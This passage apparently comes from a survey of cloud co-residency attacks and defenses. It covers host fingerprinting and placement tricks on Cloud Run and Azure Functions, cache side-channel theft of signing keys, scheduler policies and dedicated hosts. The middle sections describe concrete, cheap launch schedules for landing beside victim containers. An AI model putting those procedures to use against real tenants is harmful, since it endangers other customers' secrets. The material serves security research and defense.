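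Zhao and colleagues instead used the fingerprints to group containers that were probably on the same host, then tested each group at once. All the containers in a group load the random number generator, and each reports whether it has slowed down. Two containers on the same host are enough to cause a slowdown. If exactly three report a slowdown, they must all share a host, because splitting them across two hosts would leave one alone and unaffected. Four positive reports are ambiguous, because they could come from two separate pairs. A single test can therefore confirm a group of up to three.

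If the threshold is set so that a test detects a slowdown only when at least m containers share a host, one test can confirm that up to 2m − 1 containers are on the same host. The researchers used m = 2, so each test could cover three containers. They split larger groups into threes, confirmed each three, and then tested one container from each to check whether the threes shared a host.

This process exposes containers that have the same fingerprint but run on different hosts. To find containers that share a host but have different fingerprints, the researchers tested one container from each confirmed group together. If none slowed down, no two groups shared a host. When the fingerprints are accurate, the number of tests grows with the number of hosts rather than the square of the number of containers. Checking all 800 containers took one to two minutes and cost $1 to $3.

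These methods only work on containers that report their fingerprints, which a victim's container does not do. An attacker who has mapped a data center therefore still doesn't know which host the victim is on. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can send requests to the victim and recognize the resulting activity through a side channel.

### Base hosts and helper hosts

The researchers used a reliable fingerprint to track how Cloud Run assigned containers. In the us-east1 data center, 800 containers from one account ran on 75 hosts, usually ten or eleven to a host. After the researchers disconnected, Cloud Run kept the idle containers for about two minutes and then gradually shut them down, and nearly all were gone after 13 minutes.

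When Zhao and colleagues waited 45 minutes and launched 800 new containers, most went to the same hosts as before. The choice of hosts seemed to depend on the account rather than on which hosts still had a copy of the program, because the pattern was the same when each launch used a different, freshly built program. Two other accounts each had their own set of hosts. The researchers call such a set an account's base hosts.

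This arrangement gives customers some protection, though probably not by design. An attacker's containers keep returning to the attacker's own base hosts, so launching more of them does little to reach a victim with different base hosts.

When the researchers launched containers every ten minutes instead of every 45, containers began to appear on hosts the account had not used before. After six launches, they had reached 264 hosts. The researchers inferred that Cloud Run was balancing load. If a program had been in high demand within the last 30 minutes or so, some of its new containers went to additional hosts, which the researchers call helper hosts.

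The ten-minute interval mattered because Cloud Run used helper hosts only for new containers. When launches were two minutes apart, nearly all the old containers were still available, so each new launch mostly reused them and six launches added only 12 hosts. After ten minutes, many had shut down and Cloud Run had to replace them. After more than 30 minutes, Cloud Run no longer treated the program as in high demand.

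Each program also had its own set of helper hosts, which only partly overlapped with those of other programs from the same account, so an attacker could reach more hosts by running several programs. Shao and colleagues later simulated a scheduler modeled on Cloud Run's and found that using many different programs was much more effective than sending ever larger bursts of requests to one.

### How many victims an attacker could reach

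Zhao and colleagues compared an attacker who knew nothing about this behavior with one who exploited it. They used one attacker account and two victim accounts in three data centers in the United States. Each victim ran 100 containers by default.

The uninformed attacker launched 4,800 containers from six programs, none of which had run recently. In four of the six combinations of victim and data center, none of the containers landed beside a victim's. In the other two, the attacker reached 81% and 100% of the victim's containers because the two accounts happened to share many base hosts.

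The informed attacker also used six programs, but launched 800 containers of each program six times, at ten-minute intervals. The containers from the final launch stayed running.

| | us-east1 | us-central1 | us-west1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts found in the data center | 474 | 1,702 | 199 |
| Share of those hosts the attacker occupied | 59% | 53% | 82% |
| Uninformed attacker's coverage of the two victims | 0% and 0% | 0% and 81.0% | 100.0% and 0% |
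| Informed attacker's coverage, Gen 1 | 97.7% and 99.7% | 61.3% and 90.0% | 100.0% and 100.0% |
| Informed attacker's coverage, Gen 2 | 87.3% and 88.7% | 40.7% and 75.3% | 96.0% and 97.3% |
| Cost of the informed attack | $24 | $23 | $27 |

The attacker reached at least one victim container every time. In us-central1, the largest of the three data centers, the attacker's containers occupied 904 hosts at once. The researchers estimated the size of each data center by launching 24 programs from all three accounts until they found few new hosts, so the data centers may have had more hosts than the table shows.

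In us-east1, the attacker occupied 59% of the known hosts but reached almost all the victims' containers. If Cloud Run had spread those containers evenly, the attacker would have reached about 59% of them. Cloud Run probably used some hosts much more than others, and the attacker's helper hosts included most of the busy ones. The attacker reached a smaller share in us-central1, perhaps because of the region's size. Containers there also changed hosts more between launches, even without high demand.

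The results were similar when the victim ran 20 or 200 containers instead of 100, or used larger or smaller ones. Matching the victim's configuration, which had helped attackers in the *Repttack* simulation, made no clear difference here.

Each figure averages only three measurements, and there were only two victim accounts. The gap between the accounts in us-central1 shows how much the outcome can depend on which hosts an account happens to use. Even so, there is a large contrast with EC2, where Xu and colleagues typically needed hundreds of VMs to reach one chosen instance in 2015. On Cloud Run, the informed attacker made 28,800 container launches but paid only for the short time the containers were active, and could expect to reach most of a victim's running containers.

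The limit on new accounts is probably the main obstacle for a real attacker. Zhao and colleagues note that providers often restrict a new customer to, for example, ten containers per program, and raise the limit only after several months of steady use. An attacker would have to prepare an account months in advance. A repeat attack on the same victim would be easier, because the attacker could record the fingerprints of the victim's hosts the first time and concentrate on those hosts later.

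### Stealing a secret after placement

*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, showed that a container could extract a secret from another container on the same host. The researchers placed pairs of their own containers on Cloud Run hosts and used one to spy on the other through the processor's last-level cache. The victim created digital signatures with an outdated version of the encryption library OpenSSL, which made it an easier target than current software. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and an attacker who learns enough bits of these numbers can calculate the signing key. The attacker sent requests to the victim and searched the cache for activity that matched the signing program's timing. The researchers found a signal in 47 of 52 pairs and recovered a median of 81% of the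 bits, with an error rate of 3% among the recovered bits. The attack took about 19 seconds on average, well within the life of a typical container. AWS had dismissed attacks of this kind on EC2 as impractical, partly because other customers' activity would drown out the signal, but on Cloud Run the signal could be detected despite that activity.

Searching for the victim's regular pattern of activity might also provide the co-residency test that the placement study lacked. The attacker's own requests cause this activity, so an attacker could in principle run the search on every host they occupy and keep the hosts where it succeeds.

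### Hiding the clock

Providers could stop the fingerprinting by hiding the counter's true value from customers. In Gen 1, the operating system can intercept every read of the counter and return a false value. This makes reading the time slower, which matters for software that checks the clock constantly, such as databases and financial systems. Zhao and colleagues cite a case on EC2 in which the Cassandra database's write delay fell by 43% after it switched from a clock that required the operating system's help to the processor's counter. Intercepting reads of the counter would cause a similar kind of slowdown.

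A better solution for VMs is to adjust the timestamp counter in hardware. Recent Intel and AMD processors can change its starting value and apparent speed with no added delay. Manufacturers developed this feature mainly so that a running VM could move to another host without its clock changing speed. If a provider made every host's counter appear to run at the same frequency, the Gen 2 fingerprint would disappear.

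Hiding the clock would make it harder to learn how a platform places containers, but it would not change the placement. The informed attacker's launches follow a fixed schedule and do not depend on fingerprints, so anyone who has read the paper could repeat them for as long as Cloud Run uses base and helper hosts in the same way. To reduce the number of victims an attacker can reach, Google would have to change the scheduler.

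Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to Google in early August 2023. Google classified them as an "abuse risk" and assigned them to its Trust & Safety team. It is unclear whether Google has since changed how Cloud Run places containers or what information containers can get from the clock.

A later experiment suggests that the fingerprint also works on at least one other type of hardware. Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *SBA*, used Zhao and colleagues' fingerprints and checks to confirm that two of their own Cloud Run containers were on the same host, which had a 96-core AMD processor. The 2024 cache attack had targeted Intel machines. One container then wrote repeatedly to a single bank of memory, one of the many sections that normally work in parallel. In six runs, this slowed a memory-intensive test program in the other container by a factor of 154 to 615. Because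 the researchers owned both containers, the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could place a container on the same host as another customer's.

### Azure Functions in 2025

Shao and colleagues applied the boot-time fingerprint to Azure Functions. They first studied the scheduler in three stages of trial requests. They called one function, a small program that a customer uploads, about 100 times a second. Once its containers had shut down, they called it again alongside an identical copy. Finally, they tried different ways of grouping functions into applications, the units in which Azure customers organize their code.

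Azure placed functions differently from Cloud Run. A busy function spread to at most four machines, but after a restart it ran on a completely new set. The account did not seem to affect which machines were chosen. Functions in the same application tended to run together, while those in different applications ran on different machines. An attacker with a single account could therefore run functions on many machines by creating many applications, without having to get them placed outside a set of base hosts.

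The researchers created 64 applications with one function each and sent bursts of requests to all of them. The functions ran on an average of 230 machines, close to the maximum of 256 (four machines per function). In each of five attempts, at least one attacking container matched the fingerprint of a victim's container, and on average 1.8 of the victim's containers had a match. The experiments cost less than $25 in total.

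This evidence is weaker than that from Cloud Run because Shao and colleagues relied on matching fingerprints and did not confirm them with a covert channel. The boot-time method identifies a physical host only if the program can read the host's own counter. Wang and colleagues found that Azure ran functions inside VMs. If Azure's hypervisor resets the counter for each VM, as Cloud Run's does in Gen 2, the method gives the VM's boot time. A match could then mean that the two customers shared a VM, though Azure appeared to have stopped placing different customers in the same VM by May 2018. It could also mean that two VMs on different hosts had started in the same second, a coincidence that had caused errors in the boot-time method on Lambda. A covert-channel test would show whether the matching pairs shared a host.

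Microsoft did not classify the finding as a vulnerability and told the researchers that it already had defenses against side channels. Shao and colleagues respond that such defenses do not address the scheduler. If Microsoft's defenses work, sharing a host reveals little even with the scheduler unchanged, but customers cannot easily check whether they do.

### Sharing a single process on Cloudflare

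Some platforms put customers even closer together. Cloudflare Workers runs different customers' code in a single operating-system process and separates it into compartments called isolates. It also limits the processor time each request can use. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker could get into the victim's process and stay there long enough to steal data, but had not shown either on the live platform.

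The attack demonstrated in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) uses Durable Objects, a Cloudflare feature for code that runs in only one place at a time, to keep a script running in the same isolate for hours. To recognize a process, the attacker uses Spectre, a weakness that lets a program infer the contents of memory it should not be able to read. The attacker reads the value at a fixed address and later checks whether it is still the same, much as Zhao and colleagues used the boot time to recognize a host. After identifying the victim's process, the attacker can use Durable Objects to force the attacking code into it.

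The main public evidence on AWS Lambda is still Wang and colleagues' finding that each customer had separate VMs. It remains an open question whether an attacker can deliberately place one of those VMs on a chosen victim's host.

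## Scheduling policies that make co-residency harder

The attackers on EC2 and Cloud Run landed beside their victims more often than random placement would have put them there, because the schedulers followed patterns. A provider can weaken those patterns by changing how it chooses hosts, without altering the hardware or its customers' software. Researchers have proposed several policies for this since 2014. Most need extra hosts, and some lose much of their benefit if an attacker can open new accounts freely. It is unclear whether any large provider has adopted one for security reasons.

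### What a scheduler optimizes

A scheduler has to serve several aims at once. *RAS: Continuously Optimized Region-Wide Datacenter Resource Allocation* describes a Facebook system that has to account for random hardware failures, failures that hit many machines together, maintenance and mixed hardware. Facebook's system isn't a public cloud, but public clouds have the same problems.

Packing VMs tightly onto hosts saves money but often puts VMs launched in quick succession on the same host, which helps an attacker who launches VMs just after the victim does.

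Spreading VMs across hosts limits the damage when a machine fails. A scheduler can do this by sending each new VM to the emptiest host or, as EC2 did, by keeping one customer's VMs on separate hosts. Either policy also spreads out an attacker's batch of VMs.

Many schedulers also accept affinity rules, which let customers ask for their VMs to be placed close together, far apart or on particular hardware. Each rule reduces the number of suitable hosts, and an attacker who submits the same rules as the victim is limited to the same smaller set of hosts.

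Reusing hosts that still hold a copy of a VM's disk image speeds up launches. It also wastes a brute-force attacker's attempts, but it could help an attacker who uses the same public image as the victim.

### Packing, spreading and random choice on five hosts

Suppose a provider has five hosts, each with room for ten small VMs. Host A runs four VMs, B and C run one each, and D and E are empty. The victim launches one VM, and the attacker immediately launches up to five.

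If the scheduler packs tightly, it puts the victim's VM on A, the fullest host with room, and then puts all five of the attacker's VMs there too, although one would have been enough. But if A had already held nine VMs, the victim's VM would have taken the last place, and the attacker could not have placed one there until another VM left.

If the scheduler spreads VMs out, it places the victim on an empty host, say D, and the attacker's first VM on E. B, C, D and E then have one VM each, so the scheduler places the attacker's next four VMs on those four hosts, one on each, in some order. The attacker's first VM therefore always misses the victim, but launching five guarantees that one of them shares the victim's host.

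If the scheduler picks hosts at random, each attacker VM has a one-in-five chance of landing on the victim's host, and the chance that at least one of five VMs lands there is 1 − (4/5)^5, or 67%.

| Policy | Chance with one attacker VM | Chance with five attacker VMs |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, with room left on the victim's host | 100% | 100% |
| Packing, with the victim in the last place | 0% | 0% |
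| Spreading | 0% | 100% |
| Random choice | 20% | 67% |

Random choice prevents an attacker from improving the odds by choosing when to launch, which is possible under packing or spreading if the attacker understands the rule. However, it doesn't always give the lowest hit rate.

### Random placement within limits

A provider cannot place every VM at random because placement must also meet its efficiency constraints, as Azar explains in *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds Security*. *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds* (Azar, Kamara and colleagues, 2014) therefore treats secure placement as a form of online vector bin packing. VMs arrive one at a time, each needing resources such as cores and memory. The scheduler must assign each to a host with enough of every resource, without knowing what will arrive next. The paper's formal security goal is that attacking VMs should rarely share hosts with target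 VMs, and it covers both attackers who reach all of a tenant's VMs and those who reach only a fraction.

*Secure virtual machine placement in cloud data centers* (Agarwal and Ta, 2019) describes a scheduler that keeps a fixed number of hosts, λ, open to new VMs and picks one of them at random for each arrival. When a host is full, the scheduler closes it and opens an empty one. An attacker's VM therefore has about a 1/λ chance of landing on the victim's host while that host is open. Raising λ lowers that chance but leaves more hosts partly empty.

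Azar and colleagues combine scheduling with cryptography. They split a tenant's computation among several VMs so that an attacker must share a host with every one of them to recover the secret. If the attacker had an independent 10% chance of sharing a host with each of three VMs, the chance of doing so with all three would be 0.1%.

The algorithm does not use information about who owns a VM, so it requires no assumption about how many accounts an attacker has. Extra accounts help only by letting the attacker run more VMs.

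### Sending customers back to familiar hosts or neighbors

Other policies use a customer's history to limit how many other customers each customer shares hosts with. Han, Chan and colleagues proposed one such policy, "previously selected servers first", in 2017. According to Agarwal and Ta, the scheduler first looks for a host that runs or has run the same customer's VMs. If none has room, it uses a lightly loaded host in the current group of hosts, and it opens another group only when the current one is full. An attacker's VMs keep returning to the same hosts, much as they returned to an account's base hosts on Cloud Run.

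The weakness is that a host the customer has used before can have tenants who are new to that customer. Agarwal and Ta's policy, "previously co-located users first", therefore tracks neighbors instead of hosts. A new customer's first VM goes to a random host that is in use and has room. Later VMs can join an occupied host only if the customer has already shared a host with everyone on it. If no such host has room, the scheduler starts an empty one.

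Under this rule, two customers can meet for the first time only when one of them launches a first VM. Suppose each new customer meets k others on arrival. Among N customers there are then about N × k meetings, each involving two customers, so the average customer meets about 2k others. If a fraction p of customers are attackers, the chance of never meeting one is roughly

(1 − p)^(2k).

With 100 customers, 10% of them attackers, and k = 2, this gives 0.9^4, or about 66%. Agarwal and Ta's full calculation, which accounts for the order in which customers arrive, gives 67.4%. They measured a k of about 2.23 on ten days of Azure data from 2017, with 1,884 customers. Their calculation underestimated the protection in the simulation by 5.9% on average.

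Agarwal and Ta allow for attackers working together, but assume that attackers make up a fixed share of customers. Someone who opens accounts in bulk raises that share. If it rises from 1% to 10%, the formula with k = 2.23 predicts that the proportion of customers who never share a server with an attacker falls from 96% to 63%.

The same study simulated a provider that could identify likely attackers from their use of the processor cache and put them on separate hosts. A perfect detector would protect everyone under any placement policy, but the protection shrinks as the detector misses more attackers or wrongly flags more customers.

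*Group Instance* (Long and Duong, 2020) proposes sorting customers into groups whose size the provider sets. If only members of the same group share hosts, an attacker with one account can reach only that account's group, but each new account could join a different group.

### What the policies cost

*How to hide your VM from the big bad wolf?* (Lindemann, 2023) compared these policies on 30 days of Azure data from 2019, with 2.7 million VMs and 6,687 customers. Lindemann also proposed a less strict policy called "known users", which chooses the host where the largest proportion of the other tenants have already shared a host with the customer. In the first experiment, Lindemann treated a random 5% of the customers as attackers and left their VM launches exactly as they were in the data.

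The table also includes two ordinary policies for comparison. "Tight packing" (best fit) puts each new virtual machine on the host already in use that has the fewest free cores but still enough to run it. "One customer per host" never puts different customers' virtual machines on the same host.

| Policy | Average hosts in use | Extra hosts compared with tight packing | Customers who never met an attacker | VMs that never met an attacker |
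|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight packing | 3,787 | – | 7% | 59% |
| Known users | 3,944 | 4% | 45% | 75% |
| Familiar hosts, small groups | 4,154 | 10% | 20% | 85% |
| Random choice among hosts in use | 4,264 | 13% | 8% | 63% |
| Familiar neighbors (Agarwal and Ta) | 4,580 | 21% | 84% | 91% |
| One customer per host | 5,231 | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar hosts, large groups | 6,164 | 63% | 92% | 99% |
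| Azar and colleagues, 5% of hosts open | 7,167 | 89% | 12% | 76% |
| Azar and colleagues, 20% of hosts open | 11,322 | 199% | 14% | 82% |

The last three policies needed more hosts than giving each customer separate hosts, which protects every customer. Lindemann points out, as do Agarwal and Ta, that a provider would have no reason to use them. Azar and colleagues' algorithm had such low utilization partly because Lindemann's version closed a host once less than half of its cores or memory remained free.

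The measure also puts that algorithm at a disadvantage. It counts a customer as exposed after sharing a server with an attacker just once in a month, whereas Azar and colleagues designed the algorithm for tenants who split their secrets among several VMs. The measure also makes every policy look worse than it would in practice, unless one in 20 cloud customers is an attacker.

The policy of using familiar hosts in small groups became less effective over the month. At first, almost none of the new VMs shared a host with an attacker's VM, but by the end about 20% did. The later rate presumably applies to long-running clouds.

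Even the cheapest of these defenses would be expensive for a large provider. Hadary and colleagues valued a 1% reduction in fragmentation at about $100 million a year for Azure. If adding 1% more hosts costs a similar amount, the 4% more that the known-users policy needs would cost several hundred million dollars a year.

### When accounts are cheap

Policies based on history work only if the provider can tell that two accounts belong to the same attacker. Lindemann tested this with an attacker who launched VMs one at a time at regular intervals throughout the month, using either a single account for all of them or a new account for each one.

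In a second test, the attacker knew when particular VMs would start and launched 50 VMs in the few minutes after each one. This attacker used either one account throughout or a new one for each target. There were 8,638 targets per run. (The paper gives the interval between targets as 300 minutes, but that many targets in 30 days works out to one every five minutes.)

| Policy | Regular launches, one account: customers never exposed | Regular launches, new accounts: customers never exposed | Timed launches, one account: targets reached | Timed launches, new accounts: targets reached |
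|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight packing | 20% | 20% | 150 | 150 |
| Random choice among hosts in use | 21% | 21% | 112 | 112 |
| Azar and colleagues, 5% of hosts open | 26% | 26% | 66 | 66 |
| Familiar hosts, small groups | 78% | 27% | 95 | 33 |
| Known users | 97% | 19% | 134 | 23 |
| Familiar neighbors | 100% | 21% | 0.1 | 3.6 |

When attackers used new accounts, tracking neighbors lost almost all its benefit against regular launches. A new account had no history, so its first VM could land among any group of customers. The known-users policy did slightly worse than tight packing, which is not designed to protect anyone.

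In the timed attack, by contrast, the known-users and familiar-hosts policies let an attacker with one account reach more targets than one who kept changing accounts. This is probably because a new account's first VM goes to an unfamiliar host and the scheduler tends to place the rest there too, so 50 VMs test only a few hosts. An account with a long history has many familiar hosts or neighbors, and its VMs spread out more.

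Familiar neighbors was the strongest shared-host policy in the table against this attack, but the number of targets reached rose from 0.1 to 62 when a single-account attacker started launching two minutes before each target instead of at the same moment. An attacker who knows the policy can therefore choose the combination of accounts and timing that works best against it.

The hit rates were low in every case. Under tight packing, the attacker reached 1.7% of targets with 50 VMs per target, perhaps because a well-packed host often has no room left after the victim arrives, as in the five-host example. Choosing hosts at random gave 1.3%, close to the 1.2% that the formula from the beginning predicts for 50 VMs and 4,264 hosts.

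Timed launches succeeded most often, reaching 179 targets, when the scheduler chose the emptiest host already in use. This is probably because a newly started host is the emptiest and so receives the next several VMs. Timed launches reached no targets when the scheduler went through a fixed list of hosts in order, because 50 VMs were too few for it to get back to the victim's host. This policy also used about eight times as many hosts as tight packing.

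Even an attacker with unlimited accounts can take a long time to reach one chosen customer. Under the familiar-neighbors policy, a new account in Agarwal and Ta's data shared a host with an average of 2.23 of 1,884 customers on arrival. If every customer was equally likely to be among them, an attacker would need about 845 accounts on average to reach a particular one. Customers with VMs on many hosts would be easier to reach.

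The difficulty of opening another account therefore matters as much as the placement rule. Lindemann suggests that providers check customers' identities and either refuse a second sign-up or treat both accounts as the same user. Xu and colleagues suggest using an account's history to prevent it from launching instances abusively. Limits on new accounts, such as those that Zhao and colleagues described for serverless platforms, have a similar effect.

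### Moving VMs before a secret leaks

A provider can limit how long co-residency lasts instead of preventing it. *Nomad* (Moon, Sekar and Reiter, 2015) proposed a service that periodically moves running VMs between hosts so that no two customers share a host long enough for one to steal much information from the other.

Nomad divides time into epochs and estimates leakage from how many recent epochs two customers' VMs have spent on the same host. It ignores older epochs, assuming that customers change their secrets regularly. The estimate also depends on whether the victim's VMs hold copies of the same secret and whether the attacker's VMs share what they learn. In one example with two victim VMs and three attacker VMs over three epochs, the leakage is twice what one attacker-victim pair leaks in an epoch if neither is true, and six times that amount if both are.

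One known attack took six hours to extract a 457-bit key, a rate of 1.27 bits per minute. To counter it, Moon and colleagues suggest a window of ten 30-minute epochs, or five hours. An attacker who stayed beside the victim for the whole window would extract about 381 bits, less than the full key.

Finding the best set of moves takes too long for a large cloud. An exact solver took more than a day for 40 machines, so Nomad uses a faster approximate method. It groups hosts into clusters of about 1,500 and allows only two kinds of move, either moving a VM to a free place or swapping two VMs. It repeatedly picks the move that reduces leakage most until it reaches a fixed limit on migrations. Customers can exempt VMs that must not be interrupted. An attacker could abuse this option, but Nomad still chooses where the exempt VMs start and tends to keep one customer's VMs together.

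Nomad tracks and limits the information that leaks between each pair of customers. Moon and colleagues assume that attackers cannot work together across accounts, because accounts are hard to obtain when each requires, for example, a verified credit card. If accounts are easy to obtain, the limit fails, because attackers could collect half of a key through each of two accounts and combine the halves.

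Fast attacks are also a problem for migration. Moon and colleagues calculate that Nomad would need 30-second epochs against attacks that take two or three minutes. Because epochs that short would slow customers' applications, they recommend combining Nomad with other defenses. The signing-key attack on Cloud Run took about 19 seconds, which is shorter than one such epoch. Migration would be more useful against slower attacks, such as the one by Hertogh and colleagues, which took 15 hours on average.

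Moving VMs also places them beside more neighbors over time. Lindemann notes that this reduces the time a VM spends beside any one attacker but increases its chance of being placed beside one. Moon and colleagues found that moving VMs at random could increase the risk.

### Copying the victim's placement requests

*Repttack* shows how an attacker can use affinity rules and other placement requests to get around a scheduler's apparent unpredictability. The attacker submits a best guess at the victim's requirements, so the scheduler looks for the same kind of machine for both. The more unusual the requirements, the fewer machines qualify.

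The success rate was as high as 50% with one attacking instance and 80% with five. The experiments used a simulation and a test cluster of 40 machines, not a commercial cloud. Random placement on 40 machines would give one instance a 2.5% chance of sharing the victim's machine, and five instances about 12%.

The proposed defense adds randomness to the scheduler's choice of machine, so a program sometimes runs on a machine that suits it less well. Migration could move a VM beside an attacker if the provider continues to honor customers' requirements. A VM that needs an unusual machine can move only among the few that qualify, and an attacker with the same requirements may already be on one of them.

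How much an attacker gains by matching the victim's configuration depends on how much control customers have. On Cloud Run, where customers have little control, Zhao and colleagues found no clear benefit.

### Did Amazon change its placement policy on purpose?

Xu and colleagues write in the body of their paper that EC2 "could have adjusted its VM placement policies to suppress co-residence", which would explain why a chosen victim had become harder to reach by 2015. In the conclusion, they write that their results indicate that it had done so. They had no statement from Amazon and inferred this from three changes.

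A larger pool of hosts made co-residency harder. In 2008, Ristenpart and colleagues saw 78 hosts for the smallest instance type. In 2015, Xu and colleagues identified at least 59 racks with instances of the same type, which would be nearly 1,200 hosts if each rack had 20 servers. Both counts are minimums, so the true growth is unknown. The chance that one attacker VM would land beside a given victim had fallen only about sevenfold, from roughly 2% to 0.3%, and growth alone could explain that.

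Second, launching at about the same time as the victim no longer helped much. This looks more like a scheduler change, but Varadarajan and colleagues' results from the same year suggest that timing still mattered in at least part of EC2.

The third was the mixing of instance types on one host, which may only have been a way to pack VMs more efficiently.

Varadarajan and colleagues succeeded more often in northern California, a less popular EC2 region, which also suggests that EC2's growth made co-residency harder. A deliberate company-wide policy would presumably have protected small regions as well as large ones.

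The clearest evidence of deliberate hardening is for measures other than scheduling, such as Amazon's safeguards against network mapping. By 2018, Microsoft appears to have stopped Azure Functions from placing different customers in the same VM, but their VMs may still have shared hosts.

Outsiders cannot easily tell from measurements whether a provider randomized placement for security. Choosing randomly among equally good hosts can also keep several copies of a scheduler from competing for the same machine, and as a cloud grows, an attacker has a harder time landing a virtual machine on any particular host.

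## Dedicated hosts and whole-server accelerator rentals

Renting a whole host reduces an attacker's odds of landing beside the victim to zero, while a placement policy can only lower them. Ristenpart and colleagues recommended this in 2009 and called it "the only foolproof solution to this problem". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now sell dedicated hosts. They cost little extra for a customer who can fill one, but a great deal extra for a customer who needs a single small VM. Some of the largest VMs for AI work take up a whole server, so customers who rent them get the same separation by default.

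Ristenpart and colleagues proposed letting customers reserve machines for their own VMs, or for those of accounts they trust, and charging them for the space they leave empty. They arrived at this by ruling out the alternatives. Hiding the network would only slow an attacker. Measures to close the side channels, such as wiping caches or adding random delays, tended to be slow, incomplete or limited to one application. The provider would also have to be sure it had found every channel, and researchers kept discovering new ones. Reserving machines avoids this problem because it keeps an attacker's VM off the victim's host.

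### How much space goes to waste

Ristenpart and colleagues argued that, for any one instance type, this empty space should never cost a customer more than one machine. A provider that fills the customer's hosts one after another leaves only the last one partly empty. If the customer runs n VMs and each host holds c of them, the customer needs n/c hosts, rounded up to a whole number. The number of empty places is then

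c × ⌈n/c⌉ − n,

which is always less than c.

One of Amazon's current general-purpose hosts, the m7i, holds 96 VMs of the "large" size, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts pricing*. The waste for customers of different sizes would be:

| VMs the customer needs | Hosts | Empty places | Empty places as a share of the VMs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 9,500% |
| 10 | 1 | 86 | 860% |
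| 1,000 | 11 | 56 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 105 | 80 | 0.8% |

As expected, all four customers waste less than one host. But the smallest pays for 96 times the capacity it needs, while the waste would add little to the largest customer's bill.

In Lindemann's simulation, described earlier, giving each of 6,687 Azure customers separate hosts took 1,444 more hosts on average than tight packing, or about one extra host for every five customers. Many of those customers were probably not running VMs at the same time, so the number of extra hosts per active customer was probably higher.

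The limit of one machine assumes an ideal assignment, and real customers will often waste more. Someone who uses five families of VM may have five partly empty hosts, and someone who spreads VMs over three zones for safety may have three. Amazon reduces the problem on newer hosts by letting customers mix sizes within a family, but large sizes can still fit awkwardly. A 16xlarge VM in the m7i family uses 32 cores, but a 96-core host holds only two, probably because each VM has to fit within one of the host's two 48-core processors. Only smaller VMs can use the remaining 32 cores.

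Waste also grows as customers shut down VMs. Suppose a customer fills ten hosts with 960 VMs and later shuts down half of them, spread evenly. The remaining 480 would fit on five hosts, but the customer keeps paying for ten until someone moves them onto fewer hosts. In 2009, EC2 apparently had no way to move a running VM.

Google can move running VMs, but it needs spare hosts for one maintenance option, meant for customers whose software licences restrict them to a fixed set of servers. Google Cloud reserves one spare for every 20 hosts to receive VMs during maintenance, and charges for it. A group of 100 hosts therefore has five spares, already more than the single wasted machine in the 2009 argument.

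### What the three providers sell

Amazon introduced Dedicated Instances in 2011 and Dedicated Hosts in 2015. With Dedicated Instances, the customer chooses VMs in the usual way and Amazon keeps other customers off the hardware. The host may still run ordinary VMs from the same account, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*. With Dedicated Hosts, the customer rents a particular server, decides which VMs go on it and can keep using it. Besides security, companies may choose Dedicated Hosts because their software licences are tied to physical machines.

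Microsoft sells isolated VM sizes on Azure. Its *Virtual machine isolation in Azure* guarantees that a VM of such a size is the only one on its server, but warns that Microsoft withdraws each size when it retires the hardware. Redmond Magazine's *Azure Virtual Machine Service Gets Isolated and GPU Size Options* (2018) reported that Microsoft added two more isolated sizes in March 2018. In 2019, Microsoft added Azure Dedicated Host, which can hold several of a customer's VMs as long as they belong to the same series.

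Google began testing its version, sole-tenant nodes, with customers in June 2018. Each node is one physical server and runs VMs from only one customer project, unless the customer shares it with other projects in the same organization. Google does maintenance on its hosts about every four to six weeks. By default, it moves the VMs to another sole-tenant node during maintenance, so they stay on exclusive hardware.

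| Product | Introduced | Whose VMs can run on the host | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Dedicated Instances | 2011 | The same account's | Each VM, plus $2 an hour per region |
| AWS Dedicated Hosts | 2015 | The customer's | The whole host |
| Azure isolated sizes | By 2018 | Only the one VM | One large VM |
| Google sole-tenant nodes | 2018 | The same project's, or the organization's if shared | The whole host, plus a premium on processors and memory |
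| Azure Dedicated Host | 2019 | The customer's | The whole host |

Amazon charges the same $2 hourly fee, about $17,500 a year, whether a customer runs one Dedicated Instance in a region or thousands. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that Google's premium was 10% at launch.

To compare these pricing models, suppose a shared VM costs ten cents an hour and a host holds 96 of them. The table assumes that Amazon charges the same hourly rate for dedicated and shared VMs. AWS states this only for spot instances, which use spare capacity, so other customers may pay somewhat more. The last column applies Google's 10% launch premium to every host.

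| VMs | Shared, per hour | With Amazon's $2 fee, per hour | On whole hosts with a 10% premium, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $2.10 | $10.56 |
| 10 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $10.56 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $102 | $116 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,002 | $1,109 |

Dedicated Instances are much cheaper for a small customer, because Amazon covers most of the cost of the empty space. A single dedicated VM still costs 21 times as much as a shared one. A bank would readily pay that to protect an encryption key, but the owner of a small website probably wouldn't.

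A customer who needs a very large VM can get a server to itself at no extra charge. Microsoft priced the two isolated VM sizes it introduced in 2018 the same as the ordinary VMs they were based on, according to *New isolated VM sizes now available*. Both sizes have 64 virtual CPUs (vCPUs), the unit in which clouds sell processor capacity. A customer who needs less can divide one into smaller VMs but still pays for all 64 vCPUs.

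An Azure Dedicated Host customer also pays for the whole machine from the moment they reserve it, even if it runs nothing, as Microsoft's *A dedicated physical server to host your Azure VMs* explains. When the service launched, a host with 64 vCPUs and 256 GiB of memory cost $4.055 an hour, according to ITPro's *Microsoft launches dedicated host service alongside licensing changes*. A host with the same processor and memory now costs ¥34.392 an hour in Azure's Chinese regions.

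### What the customer still shares

A dedicated host runs only one customer's VMs, which removes every side channel that depends on sharing the machine's caches, memory or hypervisor with other customers. Launching more VMs or timing them better doesn't help the attacker. Only the victim has to buy the protection, and it works no matter how many accounts the attacker has, whereas attackers with multiple accounts defeated most of the history-based placement policies.

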